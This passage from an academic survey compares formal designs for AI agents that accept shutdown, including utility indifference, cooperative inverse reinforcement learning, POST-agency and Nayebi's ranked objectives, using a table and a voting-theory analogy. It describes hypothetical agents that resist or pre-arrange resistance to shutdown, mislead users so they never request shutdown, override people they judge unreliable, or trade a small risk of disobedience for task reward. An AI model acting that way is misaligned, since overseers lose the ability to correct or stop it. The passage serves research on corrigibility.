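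If the total reward from the task is at most 10, for example, a penalty of 11 for disobedience outweighs anything the agent could gain from the task. This answers part of Thornley's worry that an aversion to manipulation might be too weak when the stakes rise, because capping task rewards also caps the stakes.

Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of a game in which a person can switch it off and neither the person nor the agent sees everything. He then extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents. The extended theorem bounds the probability that the agent violates any of the safety requirements, even if it learned each objective with a small error and plans slightly imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate them.

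The guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned the objectives. If it underestimates the penalty in the example by half, it expects to lose only 5.5 by disobeying, and a valuable enough task will outweigh that loss. Training would therefore still have to produce a notion of deference general enough to cover new methods of manipulation, which was Thornley's other worry.

A weighted sum is still a single number, so an agent that faces a penalty of 11 for disobeying will accept a 1% risk of disobeying, an expected penalty of 0.11, to gain 0.2 on its task. A strict order of priority would rule this out but violate continuity. Nayebi's agent can satisfy all the expected utility axioms. The only condition in Thornley's first theorem that it clearly gives up is indifference to attempts to manipulate the button.

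### The designs side by side

The papers do not all say which condition their design gives up, so some entries in the second column are interpretations.

| Design | Condition dropped | What it secures | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Option Set Independence | No incentive to influence the request | No incentive to maintain the shutdown mechanism; may still mislead people | Proof under strong assumptions; counterexamples |
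| Causal indifference | Concern for how likely a request is | The same, and preparation for a request | May still mislead people | Proof under weaker assumptions; counterexample |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A goal that requests cannot inform | Shutdown when the person needs it | Overrides people it considers unreliable | Proof under strong assumptions; counterexample |
| Constrained search | Continuity | Obedience, vigilance and caution | Requires the person's true utility function | Immediate from the definitions |
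| POST-agency | Completeness, and full independence | No resistance when resisting costs something at every running time | Recklessness; may arrange in advance to resist | Proofs; grid agents and four language models |
| Ranked objectives | Indifference to attempted manipulation | Deference, access to the switch, honesty and low impact | Requires accurately learned objectives | Proofs for idealized games |

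The table resembles the one for voting rules, but it supports fewer conclusions. Each "no" in the voting table is backed by a profile that anyone can check. An entry in this table usually means that one theorem proves a design has a property in one model, and nobody has worked out how the other designs would behave in that model.

### What a characterization would require

Every characterization in voting theory begins with a fixed set of possible rules, but agent theory has no such agreed set. Carey and Everitt study policies for two decisions in the presence of a particular person, Thornley studies preferences between lotteries over trajectories, and Nayebi studies policies in repeated games with hidden information. These are different kinds of object, so nobody can combine the three sets of results the way voting theorists combine axioms.

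The papers also set different requirements. Thornley wants agents not to interfere with the shutdown button, but Thorstad accepts an agent that encourages its own shutdown, and Carey and Everitt's definitions allow an agent to shut down more often than necessary. An agent can meet one paper's standard and fail another's. For example, a length-neutral agent will mislead its user about what it is doing if that produces more paperclips at every running time, and the user may then fail to request a shutdown. This agent satisfies Thornley's condition but does not ensure vigilance.

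Most of the theorems show that certain conditions are sufficient for good behaviour, but not that only one design or family of designs meets them. Carey and Everitt's theorem proves two sets of properties equivalent, but does not describe the policies that have them. Thornley's formula comes closest to a characterization, because it describes a family of agents with one member for each choice of utility functions. But a characterization also requires a proof that these agents satisfy all the conditions. That half is usually routine, but here the coin-toss example above shows that the agents violate one of the conditions.

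No one has shown that giving up completeness is necessary, either. Thornley observes that agents described by his formula have complete preferences over lotteries that allow the same running times, and he expects deployed agents to choose only among such lotteries. Designers could therefore program an agent to follow the formula directly, and in deployment it would behave like one with incomplete preferences. Incompleteness seems to matter mainly as a way to train the behaviour.

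Voting theorists usually also prove that their axioms are independent. This is easy for Carey and Everitt's three properties. The agent that runs the electricity network fails only caution, an agent that ignores a request can fail obedience alone, and one that hides a problem from its user can fail vigilance alone. For longer lists such as Thornley's, it is harder to tell which conditions are redundant.

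The last obstacle is that trained agents satisfy the conditions only approximately. Officials who count votes correctly apply the Borda rule exactly, so they can rely on its theorems. A theorem about agents that are exactly length-neutral does not cover a language model with a length-neutrality score of 0.8. The definition of POST does not measure closeness either, since an agent that chooses the longer run 99% of the time still chooses at random and therefore counts as having no preference. Nayebi's theorem allows for small errors, but developers would have to know how large the errors were in situations that training had not covered.
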